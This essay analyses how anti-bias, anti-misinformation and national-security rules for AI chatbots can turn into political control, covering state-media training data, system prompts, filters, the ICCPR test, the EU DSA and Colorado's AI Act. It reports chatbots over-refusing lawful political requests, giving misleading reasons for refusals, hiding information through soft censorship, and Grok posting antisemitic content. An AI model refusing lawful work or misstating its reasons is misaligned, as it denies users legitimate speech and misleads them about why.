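# How anti-bias and anti-misinformation requirements for AI can become tools of political control

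## How governments can affect what a chatbot says

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Many people now ask chatbots about politics. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, about one voter in five had done so, according to a survey cited in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026). Governments impose content requirements, which are legal or contractual duties about what an AI system may, must or must not say. The stated purpose is usually to prevent bias, falsehood or danger to the nation. Officials can also use these requirements for political control, either to protect those in power from criticism or to impose their view on a contested political matter.

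The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes a test from March 2026. The Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest leaflets and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Two models wrote everything critical that the Board requested, but several others declined far more often when the target's country punishes criticism of its rulers. The Board could not determine why. Outsiders see only a model's answers, which a company can shape at several points.

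### The path from request to leaflet

Government influence on a chatbot can begin in training, before anyone uses it. In the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict what comes next. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If most of the text about a prime minister is flattering, the model has less material to draw on when a user asks for a critical leaflet.

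Governments can directly regulate the data used to train chatbots. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, gives examples with very different aims in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. France and Italy have used privacy law against companies that trained on personal data without authorisation, while China requires training data to reflect "core socialist values".

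A government that controls the press can affect training data without regulating AI. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long overlaps in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove the material just by excluding state outlets.

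The same team then trained a small open model, Llama 2, further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. State-written text can therefore shift a model's answers, but its effect on commercial models is harder to establish because their developers do not disclose their training data. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. It does not seem to be fading, since Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed state-media phrases at higher rates than the models of 2023 and 2024.

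In the next stage, post-training, developers teach a model how to answer and what to decline by showing it sample answers and rewarding the kinds that raters prefer. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the text it first learned from already had its own slant. The outcome is therefore not a removable filter over a neutral core, and a refusal to answer can be part of the model itself.

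Governments can influence post-training in several ways. They can require testing or filing before launch. Chinese developers must file a security self-assessment with the country's internet regulator before they release a model, which gives them a reason to train out any answer that might delay approval. Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. A US executive order of July 2025 reserved federal contracts for AI systems free from "top-down ideological bias". The Global Network Initiative notes that nobody has defined this phrase objectively. A government that funds or owns the developer can influence the model's aims from inside, with no published rule for anyone to challenge. Public funding alone is poor evidence of interference, though. France, Germany and Switzerland have all backed national models, and India pays for AI tools in its local languages.

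When a user sends a request, the developer places hidden instructions in front of it, called the system prompt, which set the tone of the answer and may restrict its subject. The developer can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so editing them is a convenient response to informal pressure, meaning threats or requests by officials that influence a company without a formal legal order. The attorney general of Missouri threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias, and members of Congress wrote to Elon Musk's company xAI about antisemitic and violent posts by its chatbot, Grok. A company could respond to either complaint by editing a line of the system prompt. Companies also change their chatbots' answers for their own reasons or by mistake. xAI, for example, has acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's responses steered it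 towards a particular political topic.

An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer on its way to the user. Lin describes filters in the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. A user might get an error message, which researchers call hard censorship, or a bland text that avoids the point, which they call soft censorship. Soft censorship is harder to detect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, looks for it by comparing the model's written reasoning with its final answer to find information that appears only in the reasoning.

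Liability for outputs pushes developers towards heavier filtering and stricter post-training. If the law punishes a company when its model writes a forbidden leaflet, but not when it refuses to write a lawful one, refusing is safer for the company. The result is over-removal, in which companies block or refuse lawful speech to avoid the risk of a penalty. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem in authoritarian states. Research on Chinese censorship suggests that the authorities tolerate a good deal of criticism, which helps them spot failing policies and officials, and concentrate on suppressing messages that could bring people together to act. A developer gains nothing from allowing criticism but bears the legal risk, so its model may refuse more than the state itself would suppress.

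Governments can also act after a chatbot's answer is published. Grok replies to users in public posts on X, so a court can order its posts taken down as it could a person's. Turkish courts have blocked at least 12 Grok posts since February 2025 on grounds of national security and public order, according to a count by the monitoring group Expression Interrupted, cited in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). The posts concerned allegations about officials, politicians and public institutions, including claims of favouritism. Some governments, including those of Russia, Turkey and China, have blocked entire AI services.

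Many chatbots search the web for current pages and add what they find to the user's request before the model answers. A government can influence this step by publishing a great deal of its own material or by ordering critical pages offline. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, and reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur web text from which models learn. Press control therefore affects chatbots both during training and when they search for an answer, and speakers of languages with little other text online are the most exposed to it.

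Many of these methods don't require a law about AI. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that governments in twelve countries and regions often relied on older rules, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda. Some refusals also come from a company's own policies rather than from a government. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, a 2025 study of six jurisdictions and eight AI companies, treats these policies as a system of rules alongside national law.

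### Why a chatbot differs from a social media platform

If the user had written the leaflet and posted it online, the platform would have been an intermediary, a company that carries or hosts other people's content. Censorship of platforms follows a familiar pattern. *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu's campaign account* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X complied with a Turkish court order to restrict the presidential campaign account of Ekrem Imamoglu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul, but challenged it in court. Anyone could see which account the order targeted, and X had a specific order to contest.

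Because a chatbot writes its answers itself, the company behind it has a weaker claim to safe harbour, which protects intermediaries from legal liability for their users' content, usually if they meet certain conditions. The main safe harbour law in the United States is Section 230, and *As Section 230 Turns 30* (Hiroki, 2026) describes a panel at which its coverage of AI output was still in dispute. Companies with weaker protection have more reason to make their chatbots refuse to answer.

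Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made the request sees a refusal. Refusals also reach further into private work than moderation of published posts does, because a model can decline to draft or translate something before anyone publishes it.

Even users may misunderstand why a chatbot responded as it did. In the Oversight Board test, when asked from Australia for a leaflet against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. Other replies cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, yet the same model produced the leaflet when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board cautions that such explanations are unreliable evidence of the real cause, however confident they sound.

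A user's prompt, however, may leave a clear trace. According to *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), investigators can ask an AI company to identify whoever entered a particular prompt. The US case in the paper concerned child safety, and the demand was suitably narrow. The same kind of demand could identify someone who used a chatbot to write a protest leaflet, even before it was printed.

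Restrictions trained into a model's weights can also affect users outside the country that required them. One model can underlie a consumer chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and a small firm's writing app, in many countries at once. Platforms can limit a national order's effect to one country by geo-blocking, which hides a post there and leaves it up elsewhere. A chatbot company can do something similar with filters and hidden instructions, because these belong to its own service, though many companies apply the same policies worldwide. Restrictions in the weights are present in every copy of the model. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can retrain the model to weaken the restrictions, and independent groups have reduced DeepSeek-R1's political refusals this way while keeping most of its other abilities. Users of closed models can't do this because they don't have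 access to the weights.

Pressure over what a chatbot says can come from several governments at once. *DOSYA* (2026), a file by Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency, describes the response after Grok produced insults and profanity. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and Poland took its concerns to the European Commission, which pointed to X's duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Turkish academics called for a national language model under Turkey's control.

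### Three families of requirement

Most content rules that raise the problem of political control require AI to be unbiased, truthful or protective of the nation. Rules against bias address discrimination, such as a hiring program that marks applicants down for their race or sex. Rules about truth address deception and harmful errors, including the false legal citations that have turned up in courts, which Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026) mentions. Rules to protect the nation address dangers such as incitement to violence and cyberattacks.

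Any of these requirements could apply to the leaflet. An official could call it biased because it attacks only one party, false because it disputes a government statistic, or a threat to security because it invites people to a protest. Under human rights law, a limit on speech must be set out in clear law, serve a permitted aim and be necessary, but someone independent has to apply this test.

### What "regime type" means

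Regime type is the extent to which a country has independent courts, free elections and a free press. Courts can overturn a government order about what a chatbot says, and voters can remove the government that gave it. Newspapers can report pressure that officials put on a company in private. Where these institutions are weak, the same legal wording gives officials much more room to control what a chatbot says.

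Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation, scores countries on a range of indicators and rates them free, partly free or not free. The Oversight Board used these ratings to choose countries for its test. It also considered whether governments enforce their laws against criticism, because the laws alone can be misleading. UNESCO counts 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, but many of them rarely enforce laws against insulting officials.

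The ratings are also not enough to judge individual cases. Turkey is rated not free, yet X could challenge an order in court there, and governments in free countries press AI companies too. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, compare the Trump administration's demand for "neutral models" with a Dutch pre-election warning about chatbots, and find the same worry about political bias behind both.

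## When a rule about AI content becomes political control

A rule about AI content becomes political control when it shields those in power from criticism or imposes their view on a contested political matter. Governments of every type put pressure on AI companies, so the test is how officials use the rule, and the country that made it is at most a clue. A harmless-sounding rule against bias counts if officials use it against their critics. A badly worded rule that has never had either effect doesn't count, though officials could easily use it that way. A rule can also protect those in power without any prosecution, as when a developer trains its model to decline to write leaflets about the prime minister because it fears the law.

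### Regulation, editorial choice and accident

Ordinary regulation also limits what companies may publish. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that lead users to fraudulent payment pages. Some use AI-generated images of public figures who appear to recommend an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did too little to assess and reduce the risk. Removing these advertisements protects users from losing money and doesn't shelter politicians from criticism, even if some of the impersonated figures are politicians. Meta can also read the Commission's file and reply before any decision.

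A company makes an editorial choice when it decides for its own reasons how its chatbot should handle a subject. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight models responded to the same 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Outright refusals have become rare, it finds, though some models still argue against the position a user has asked them to defend. The study attributes this mainly to the companies' design choices, because the models' training data probably don't differ much. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba was the clearest exception. It refused systematically, and the study links its low ranking to state control.

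An editorial choice becomes political control when officials order it, pay for it or obtain it by threats. Without such involvement, the choice may be one-sided or foolish, but it isn't political control. The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five kinds: binding law, non-binding guidance, investment, procurement, and diffuse or informal action, which includes private pressure known as "jaw-boning". Calling an AI system's refusal political control requires evidence that at least one of these interventions contributed to it.

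A chatbot's answers seldom provide that evidence, because a law, a company's decision and an accident can all produce the same refusal. In the Oversight Board's test, models refused on average 34 per cent of requests for critical material about places that restrict speech, against 14 per cent for places that permit it. A leaked instruction, a contract clause or a sudden rise in refusals after a minister's threat would help to identify the cause. Accidental over-removal can become political control if officials learn that a rule makes companies block lawful criticism and keep the rule for that reason.

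### The three-part test

International human rights law has a more developed test for restrictions on speech. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty binding the states that have joined it, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the authoritative interpretation of that article by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. The state must show that a restriction has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, and is necessary and proportionate.

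The human rights at issue are those of a chatbot's users, since the chatbot itself has none. Someone who asks it for a protest leaflet is seeking information and preparing to impart it. The comment predates today's chatbots, but it covers every electronic and internet-based form of expression and applies the test to restrictions on search engines and other systems that help people communicate. The Covenant doesn't bind companies directly, so the Oversight Board judges them by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect human rights and look for ways to honour them when a government's demands conflict with them.

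To have a legal basis, a restriction must be set out in a public law that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it and that doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. A ministry's private request to edit a system prompt fails this condition because it isn't public. A published duty to avoid "harm to national unity" very probably fails too, because it is too vague. A newspaper editor can ask a lawyer whether a particular article would breach such a duty, but an AI developer has to turn it into training examples and filter settings before knowing what users will request. The wording doesn't make clear whether the model may write, for example, a leaflet about closed hospitals.

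The permitted aims are respect for the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals, and they don't include truth or neutrality. A government that forbids false or biased output must therefore connect the output to one of the listed aims, as it can when a biased hiring program violates applicants' right to equal treatment. Sparing a leader embarrassment doesn't qualify, since the Committee regards all public figures, including heads of state, as legitimately open to criticism. It also says states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. Even a permitted aim may not justify a particular restriction. In a case against South Korea, the Committee held that national security did not justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute and called for a national strike. A chatbot's leaflet for a peaceful strike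 would have a strong claim to the same protection.

To show necessity, the state must identify a precise threat and establish "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. It must also choose the least intrusive measure that would work. Proportionality depends partly on the means of dissemination. The connection to any harm is weak when a model drafts a text for one reader, who may throw it away, and stronger when a chatbot gives thousands of people the same dangerous medical advice. Developers can often correct a wrong figure or show its source, which is less restrictive than refusing to discuss the subject. If only one country bans a text, a filter in that country restricts fewer people than a change to the model's weights. The Committee also considers general bans on particular sites and systems incompatible with Article 19, which makes it hard to justify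 blocking an entire AI service.

The test allows some restrictions. The Committee accepted the transfer of a Canadian teacher to a non-teaching post after he published material hostile to a religious community, because the transfer protected the rights of pupils of that faith. Political control is very unlikely to pass, since the Committee says that punishing a publisher solely for criticising the government can never be necessary. Rules that do not protect anyone in power can also fail. For example, a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the speakers of another, fails if the state could protect them without restricting speech. Human rights bodies have built their proposals for AI on this test.

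### The argument that vague content rules protect governments

The three-part test applies to one restriction at a time. A more general argument predicts that rules containing words such as "unbiased", "true" or "harmful to unity" will drift towards political control, whatever their drafters intended. It has four premises:

1. The key words have no agreed content on contested political questions.
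2. Someone must fix their meaning.
3. The law gives that task to a body the government controls.
4. Companies face punishment when their models say too much, and rarely when they say too little.

If all four are true, the rule will tend to protect the government.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce negative effects on civic discourse. Lisbon Public Law's *Efeitos negativos no discurso cívico e processos eleitorais* points out that the Act never defines those effects. One of the Act's explanatory recitals only repeats the phrase.

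Many false claims are plainly false. If polling stations close at eight, a chatbot that tells voters nine is wrong whatever their politics. The argument about political control should not extend to rules that cover only such facts. The claims in political leaflets are usually harder to judge. A leaflet might say that unemployment has risen when the official figure has fallen, because its author thinks the government counts the unemployed badly. It might also say that the government has betrayed the unemployed, which no statistic could settle. The UN Human Rights Committee makes a similar distinction for defamation. It says truth should be a defence and the law should not apply to statements that nobody could verify. It also urges states to consider not penalising false statements about public figures that were published in error and without malice.

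Judges could decide what the disputed words mean, narrowing a vague phrase case by case until officials and companies know roughly what it covers. Where judges are independent, this is a serious safeguard. One ruling that a leaflet about closed hospitals does not harm national unity could protect every similar leaflet after it.

However, courts can rule only on cases that are brought to them, and chatbots lead to few. X had a specific order to contest over Imamoglu's account. A developer that has trained its model to refuse has no such order, and the user may never learn that the model refused because of a law. A cautious company's broad reading of the law can therefore last for years without a judge reviewing it.

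How much the government controls the body that makes the decisions varies most from country to country, so it largely determines where the argument applies. A regulator can be independent if its members have fixed terms and protection from dismissal, its budget is secure, and companies can appeal its decisions. For broadcasting, the Committee recommends an independent licensing authority. China, by contrast, requires developers to file with a state regulator before launch, and India's short takedown deadline gives companies little time to question an official order.

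Legal safeguards don't remove the danger entirely, because officials can use a regulator's powers as a threat. *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), an essay from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how Brendan Carr, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, publicly pressed Disney to take the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel off the air and threatened to review broadcasters' licences. The United States has independent courts and strong constitutional protection for speech, but a broadcaster may still give way to avoid a long court case.

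### The cost of answering and the cost of refusing

HIIG's essay defends the Digital Services Act but accepts the reasoning behind the last premise, that lopsided penalties make companies too cautious. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be.

Let p be the chance that an authority rules an answer unlawful, L the penalty if it does, and V the value to the company of giving the answer. The company refuses when

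p × L > V

Suppose, for illustration, that the company earns 5 from each leaflet it writes and pays a penalty of 1,000 for each unlawful one. It refuses any request where p, the chance that the leaflet is unlawful, is above 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If 10,000 people ask for leaflets, each with a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful, writing them all would earn the company 50,000 and cost it 100,000 in expected penalties. It therefore refuses all 10,000 requests, although about 9,900 of the leaflets would have been lawful.

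Vague wording makes this worse by raising p for lawful answers. A developer could put the risk of most leaflets close to zero under a clear law, but it can't be 99.5 per cent sure about many of them if the law imposes a duty to avoid harm to national unity.

A company's caution favours the government when the body that decides whether content breaks the rule answers to ministers. Caution alone would suppress attacks on the government and the opposition equally. Suppose the company estimates a 2 per cent risk of a penalty for writing a leaflet against a minister, and a 0.2 per cent risk for one against an opposition leader. If the penalty and the value of the work are the same for both, it refuses to write the first and agrees to write the second, even though neither leaflet is likely to be unlawful and no official has asked it to refuse.

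The law can change the result by making wrongful refusal costly too. If W is the penalty for refusing a lawful request, the company refuses when p × L > V + (1 − p) × W. With the same kind of invented numbers, the thresholds are as follows:

| Penalty for an unlawful answer (L) | Value of answering (V) | Penalty for a wrongful refusal (W) | The company refuses when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
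| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | about 50% |

Cutting the penalty tenfold has the same effect as raising the value of answering tenfold. The threshold also rises if the authorities miss most violations, because a company fined 1,000 for only one violation in ten faces an average penalty of 100 per violation.

Real companies set policies for whole subjects rather than weighing the risk of each answer, and they care about their reputation as well as fines. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI engaged with a wider range of views than they did in 2024, which suggests that companies will accept some risk where the law is fairly lenient and refusals annoy customers.

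Regulators can also treat over-removal as a harm. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* quotes an official EU report's statement that over-moderation "may negatively affect civic discourse". The article warns against taking the report at face value, because the report came out while the US government was accusing the EU of censorship. HIIG also wants national regulators to tell platforms that careless blocking can itself be a systemic risk. Regulators who did this would raise W in the calculation, but a company will take W seriously only when a regulator acts on it.

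Someone could accept all four premises and still want a rule, because doing nothing leaves voters exposed to deception. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews Romania's presidential election of November 2024, Germany's federal election of February 2025 and Poland's presidential election of May 2025, and finds the Act's record in protecting them sobering. Those elections support the case for protecting voters, but they are poor evidence for broad wording, since a broad duty was already in force. A narrow rule about a specific deception might protect voters better and give officials less to misuse.

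### Fake voting instructions and Holocaust denial

A ban on fake voting instructions is the easiest kind of election rule to defend. Someone might ask a chatbot for a notice falsely telling voters in one district that they can vote by text message. The Committee accepts that states may restrict expression to protect the right to vote, for example when it intimidates or coerces voters. A notice that tricks people out of voting does similar damage, and anyone can check whether it is false.

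The election authority decides where and how people vote, so its information on those points is definitive. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that companies direct users to official information on how and where to vote. A chatbot can do this with a link, which also helps users when the chatbot gets the date wrong.

The authority cannot prove that it counted the votes honestly just by saying so. If officials extended the ban to claims of fraud, they would be judging accusations against themselves or their own side, and the rule would start to meet the definition of political control. The Committee draws a similar limit by protecting calls to boycott an election where voting is voluntary. A defensible ban would cover false statements about when, where and how to vote, but not arguments about whether to vote or whom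 to trust.

Holocaust denial laws are a harder case. The historical fact is beyond reasonable dispute, and the laws protect a community that suffered genocide, so punishing a false account of the past doesn't by itself make them political control. They can still conflict with the three-part test. The Committee says that states may not impose general bans on expressing erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), however, it found no violation in the conviction of an academic who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews, because the restriction protected the Jewish community from antisemitism. The two positions are compatible if the state has to show that the speech harms other people's rights, not just that it is false.

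A law of the same form could easily become political control. If a government banned "false accounts" of its own army's conduct in a war, it would be protecting itself, and the facts might well be in dispute. A memory law's purpose is therefore hard to judge from its form without knowing which history it protects and who benefits.

A crude filter for Holocaust denial would also refuse a teacher who asks a chatbot to set out deniers' claims so that pupils can refute them. National laws also differ. HIIG notes that the US First Amendment protects Holocaust denial, so a company with one worldwide policy will either restrict speech that is lawful in the United States or permit speech that is a crime in Germany.

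### The EU's duty to protect civic discourse

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must regularly assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

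The duty now extends to a chatbot. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the duty covers them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even if it isn't treated that way, they argue, the assessment should examine how the model's design, from its training data to its choice of sources, affects the information people receive.

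Critics object first to the wording. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the listed risks as broad and ambiguous enough to cover a huge range of policy issues. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues call the provisions poorly defined, although they rank the EU second of six jurisdictions for protecting speech in generative AI. *The Digital Services Act*, a paper from the Irish policy institute IIEA, warns that companies and the Commission may decide which information harms civic discourse and reduce its visibility, with too little accountability.

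American critics go further and accuse the Commission of censorship. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report published under the committee's Republican majority, says that the Commission "weaponizes" the Act. The committee's announcement, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), describes more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 at which, it says, the Commission pressed platforms to change their worldwide moderation rules. The claim is based on subpoenaed company documents. The committee is a party to a political dispute with the EU, but the allegation deserves attention because published enforcement records would not show informal pressure. Some of the alleged pressure also predates the Act, whose duties first applied to large services in August 2023. That part of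 the complaint is about officials' access to companies, which repealing the Act would not end.

Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had already answered an earlier version of the accusation in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which compares the Act's rules on removing illegal content with US laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright. The comparison is fair for illegal content, but it doesn't resolve the concern about civic discourse, because companies must also consider lawful content, including disinformation, when they assess risks to civic discourse.

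HIIG's essay defends the Act more broadly, arguing that it limits private power over speech by giving users a right to challenge the removal of their posts and making platforms explain their decisions. The Act also leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU and national laws, and companies must consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures. The essay still warns that risk management could become a form of indirect steering by the state.

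Regulators' use of the duty is better evidence than either side's description of it. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, published its first annual report on systemic risks in November 2025. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the report lists disinformation, foreign manipulation and algorithmic amplification among the risks to civic discourse, elections and public security. Recent enforcement has mostly concerned other matters. The case against Meta is about fraud, X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for transparency failures, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* is about a recommendation system that draws users into "rabbit holes" of harmful content. None of these cases punishes a company for carrying criticism of the Commission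 or a European government.

Some observers complain that the Act does too little. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by two European civil society groups, found that platforms made no meaningful progress between their first and second sets of reports in describing and addressing threats to civic discourse and elections. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, discusses the Commission's investigation into Grok, after users of X generated and spread at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect with more contested kinds of harm if regulators can't enforce the Act in this case.

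On this evidence, the civic discourse duty is not political control, though it has two of the features that make political control possible. Its key phrase is undefined, and the EU's executive, the Commission, enforces it. Independent courts, the requirement to consider free expression and official warnings about over-moderation reduce the danger. These safeguards would reduce it further if the Commission published its requests to companies, including those it makes in private meetings.

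The duty will be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network. A platform can reduce many risks without judging opinions, for example by labelling state-controlled accounts or slowing the spread of posts that people share without reading. These measures don't work for a chatbot, whose answers aren't posted by accounts or spread through a feed. OpenAI can add links to election authorities and show ChatGPT's sources, but beyond such steps, reducing a risk to civic discourse means changing what ChatGPT says about politics. Either writing a leaflet that harshly attacks a candidate or refusing to write it could count as such a risk.

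## What "unbiased" can mean: discrimination, balance and ideological neutrality

A rule that requires "unbiased" AI can target any of four faults. A model may treat groups of people unequally or produce unequal results for them. It may lean measurably towards one political side. It may follow a doctrine that the rule's author rejects, such as a theory about racism. Or it may give answers that people in power find unflattering.

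| What "biased" means | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment or results | A hiring model recommends fewer women than men | A count of outcomes for each group |
| Political slant | A chatbot writes one party's leaflets and declines the other's | A comparison of matched requests |
| A disfavoured doctrine | A chatbot mentions systemic racism when it explains a pay gap | A list of doctrines, which someone has to write |
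| Unflattering answers | A chatbot ranks the president last | An official's objection |

Anyone can check a count of hiring recommendations by repeating it, but a list of disfavoured doctrines mostly records what its author dislikes. Laws and contracts often use only the word "bias", so an official can apply a rule written for one of these faults to another. If a contract requires a company to report any increase in "output bias", one official might look for a hiring model that has begun to reject more women, and the next might object that a chatbot has become ruder about the president. India's 2024 advisory on bias and the non-discrimination clause in China's generative AI rules raise the same question of meaning. The United States is a good place to study this question because state and federal officials there have used "bias" in all four senses since 2024.

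### A hiring model with a ratio of 0.75

Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A for a job, and 45 of 100 from group B. Group B's recommendation rate is then 0.75 times group A's. US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the model would have reached 0.8 by recommending 48 applicants from group B. If the model favoured neither group, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 3 times in 100. The ratio is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine whether the model is biased, because two very different situations produce it.

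In one situation, 60 people in each group could do the job well. The model identifies all 60 in group A but misses 15 in group B, perhaps because it lowers the scores of people with employment gaps. These gaps are more common in group B and are unrelated to performance in this job. If the developer removes that criterion, the model becomes fairer and more accurate.

In the other situation, the job requires a licence held by 60 people in group A and 45 in group B. All of the model's recommendations are correct. To reach the warning line, the employer would have to recommend three unlicensed people from group B or turn away four licensed people from group A. Either change would make the recommendations worse.

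Employers seldom know which situation they are in. They can't observe who would have done the job well, so developers often train hiring models on managers' past ratings. If those managers undervalued people from group B, the model's scores for that group will also be too low, but they will look accurate when the developer checks them against the same ratings. A regulator will describe an adjustment to the model as removing bias or as distortion depending on whether they trust the ratings.

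It also matters how the scoring is adjusted. Dropping the employment-gap criterion changes the rule for every applicant, but adding five points to every group B applicant's score treats individuals differently because of their group. Many people regard that as discrimination, even when the aim is to correct an earlier wrong.

Both views appeared in the dispute over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case about two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in results between groups. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination meant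 to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. One of its officials said that laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results".

That complaint fits the licence case, where the model was right, but not the employment gaps case, where the unadjusted model gave the false results. The objection to the diversity exemption is stronger because the law treated discrimination differently according to its purpose. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the lawsuit as an emerging battleground between developers' free speech rights and rules on algorithmic discrimination.

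### What Colorado's AI Act now requires

Colorado replaced its AI law before a court could rule. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the act drops the "algorithmic discrimination" framework, moves away from broad impact assessments, and instead gives rights to people who receive an unfavourable decision.

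Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. An employer that used the hiring model would have to tell applicants about it beforehand. After rejecting someone, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the model's part in it. The applicant could then ask which model it was and what kinds of personal data it used, correct factual errors, and have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person would have to look at the evidence and have the authority to overrule the model. Applicants could correct facts such as a wrong employment date, but not predictions or scores.

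The model's developer must tell the employer what the model is for, what kinds of data it learned from and where it is known to fail. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins.

None of this requires the employer to raise 45 recommendations to 48. But applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the act confirms that a court may hold both the employer and the developer liable, in proportion to their fault. Unequal results therefore remain a legal risk, but a court would examine them case by case, using evidence about the job.

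The act would be hard to use for political control. It does not cover search or content moderation, and it exempts general chatbots if their terms of use prohibit using them for such decisions and they are not marketed or configured for that purpose, so an official could not use it to stop a chatbot from writing a protest leaflet.

It still has powerful opponents. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a court has stayed enforcement of both the new act and the old one until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on AI accuracy also singles out Colorado's law, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the proposal. EFF disputes that the law makes companies suppress accuracy. EFF seems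 right about the new act, because a duty to explain a decision doesn't change what the model recommends.

### Executive Order 14319

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, 2025).

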